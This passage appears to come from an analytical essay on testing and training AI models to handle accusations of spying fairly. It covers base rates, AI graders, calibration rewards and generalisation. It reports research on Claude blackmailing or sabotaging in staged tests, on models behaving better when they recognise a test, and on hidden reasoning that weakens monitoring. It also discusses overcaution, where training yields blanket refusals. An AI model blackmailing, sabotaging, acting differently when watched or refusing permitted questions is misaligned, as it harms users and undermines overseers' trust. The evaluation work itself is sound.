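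Most of the dossiers should describe innocent people, and many of those should contain suspicious details, because a file that resembles a spy story can lead the model to conclude that the person is a spy. The method still depends on the testers' assumptions about how often agents and innocent people receive hidden payments. Nobody has measured either rate in real life, so a model that is well calibrated on invented officials could still be badly calibrated on real ones.

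Real cases avoid that weakness if the outcome came after the model's training data ends. For example, testers could let a model trained on text up to January 2026 search only pages published before a chosen date. If that date is 1 March, the model should report no accusation against Eileen Wang, the Arcadia mayor. If it is 1 June, the model should report her guilty plea. The British case against Christopher Cash would test the opposite change, from a charge to an acquittal.

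These cases are much better for testing whether a model reports the record accurately than for testing its probability estimates. About 90 per cent of American federal defendants plead guilty, so a model that assumed every defendant was guilty would look well informed, and there are few new cases each year. Quelle and colleagues add new claims to their benchmark every week. A test of accusations could likewise add each new charge, acquittal and planted story as it appeared.

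### Unreliable graders and recognisable tests

People cannot easily read thousands of long answers, so companies use AI graders, which make mistakes. In its political test, OpenAI used GPT-5's reasoning version to grade answers, including some written by the same model. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't get perfect scores.

Grading rare mistakes has the same base-rate problem as looking for spies. Suppose a model falsely accuses someone in 6 of 600 answers, and the grader catches 95 per cent of false accusations but also flags 5 per cent of the good answers. It will flag about 35 answers, and about 30 of them will be fine. The measured error rate will be nearly 6 per cent, although the true rate is 1 per cent. People can fix this with little work by reading every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. The grader should also have the correct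 record of the case so that it doesn't rely on memory.

A model may behave better if it recognises a test, and a test with an invented councillor and a neat file of evidence is easy to recognise. Reading a model's written reasoning has given testers some help, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

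Testers can make their prompts more realistic by placing the accusation within an ordinary task, such as sorting an inbox. They can also compare the results with real conversations. OpenAI applied its political test to a sample of ChatGPT's traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed signs of bias. That is reassuring about ChatGPT as a whole, but few conversations are political. If 1 conversation in 10,000 concerned a supposed foreign agent and the assistant mishandled every one, the overall rate would still be 0.01 per cent. To measure this behaviour, OpenAI would have to calculate the error rate among relevant conversations only. It would also need strict privacy rules, because those conversations contain accusations against real people.

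### Training step by step

Developers can start by writing down the behaviour they want. OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates many principles with a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, often a hard one near the line between acceptable and unacceptable. For accusations, a useful pair of prompts might describe the same councillor, who pleaded guilty in the first prompt but had the charge dropped by prosecutors in the second. The good answer to the first states the offence plainly, and the good answer to the second opens by saying that prosecutors dropped the charge.

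The developers can then train the model on documents that discuss the principles, on example conversations, or on both. In preference training, people or AI raters choose the better of two answers. A separate preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that it scores highly. A rater who already suspects the councillor may prefer the answer that agrees with that suspicion, so raters need to see the record before they choose.

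Preference models can also be wrong about unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in staged scenarios. Choosing training examples by their preference-model scores worked less well than having another model check how the assistant behaved. The researchers think the preference model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in those scenarios.

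Rewards can also teach a model to state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model to give an answer and its confidence *q* that the answer was right. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A confident wrong answer therefore earns close to −1, and an unsure wrong answer earns close to 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model does best by stating *q* = *p*, and its average reward is then

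*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that was 30 per cent sure of its best answer would earn about −0.31 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence.

The main experiment resembles the problem of judging whether someone is a secret agent, because the decisive evidence was often missing. Each question needed two passages of text, and the researchers removed one or both from two-thirds of the questions. After ordinary training, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the new reward it was 0.03, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1 per cent instead of 63.0). On six sets of unfamiliar questions, ordinary training widened the gap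 from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward narrowed it to 0.21. A model with a gap of 0.21 is still far too unreliable to estimate whether someone is a spy.

The reward barely penalises large relative errors about rare events. If an official has a 0.1 per cent chance of being an agent and the model estimates 1 per cent, it exaggerates the risk tenfold but loses only 0.000081 points on average. Developers could get around this by training on invented groups in which agents are much more common, and by stating a different base rate each time so that the model has to use it.

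*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a simpler change, which is to tell the model how sure it must be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake costs 9 points. At 99 per cent, which might suit an accusation of spying, it costs 99.

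The paper argues for adding such rules to the popular tests that developers already compete on, because a few special tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. This is a fair objection to relying on the 720 prompts alone, since a model that is rewarded for guessing in hundreds of other tests may well guess about the councillor too.

### Does the training carry over?

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found a clear example when they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the example answers also discussed the assistant's values and ethical reasons.

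A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, although they looked nothing like the test. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training directly on test-like cases did not improve the audit results. The researchers therefore consider direct training risky, since it can make a problem harder to detect without removing it.

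A company that trained its assistant on the 720 prompts would therefore learn little from testing it on the same prompts. It could instead train the assistant on related dilemmas, such as whether an editor should publish an unproven claim or how a manager should respond to a rumour about an engineer. The answers would explain why copied reports add no evidence and why readers are entitled to know about a conviction. The company could then check whether the assistant also applies this reasoning to other accusations, such as a claim that a neighbour is a police informer.

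Nobody has shown that this would work for accusations. Blackmail is mainly an ethical failure, but overrating a rumour is partly a failure to judge evidence. An assistant with excellent values may still not know how often honest academics leave foreign jobs off disclosure forms.

Researchers at Anthropic have reached both pessimistic and hopeful conclusions about training in general. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An assistant trained to handle accusations could therefore answer "Is my councillor a Chinese spy?" well but still write "possible foreign ties" in a background check on the same councillor.

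*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is more encouraging. AI agents developed training methods for ten known failings, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. However, all ten failings already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. There is no such test for unfounded accusations, so writing a good one may be the most useful first step.

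### How a model could learn to refuse everything

Training only against false accusations could easily produce an assistant that refuses to discuss the subject. If every example shows an innocent person and a user demanding a "yes", "I can't discuss whether people are foreign agents" is a safe reply to all of them. The examples would not teach the model that this reply is wrong when the user asks about Victor Manuel Rocha, the former ambassador who admitted spying for Cuba.

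Heavy penalties for mistakes could have the same effect. Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent sure that the person the user means is the one a court convicted, and not someone else with the same name. With a penalty of 99 points, answering scores an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so the assistant does better by withholding the conviction. A better answer would report the conviction and warn that it might be a different person's. A scheme with categories only for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" gives no credit for that warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes these three categories as incomplete. Developers could give separate credit for a correctly qualified answer, and deduct points for withholding something on the public record.

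The reasons given for examples may determine which lesson a model learns from them. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing their written principles before the usual training on examples. Two models could then learn different values from identical examples, depending on the documents. An example in which an assistant declines to call a neighbour a spy fits both "do not go beyond the evidence" and "avoid controversial subjects". The documents would have to make clear that the first principle is the right one, and that it also requires the assistant to report a guilty plea.

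The examples should include true accusations as well as false ones. *Beyond Belief* tried this with its notices, training two models on false notices and genuine counterparts. Both models became less likely to carry out harmful instructions from real attacks they had not seen in training, but both also lost some usefulness, one more than the other. A company that trained its assistant this way would still need to measure needless refusals as carefully as false accusations after every round of training.
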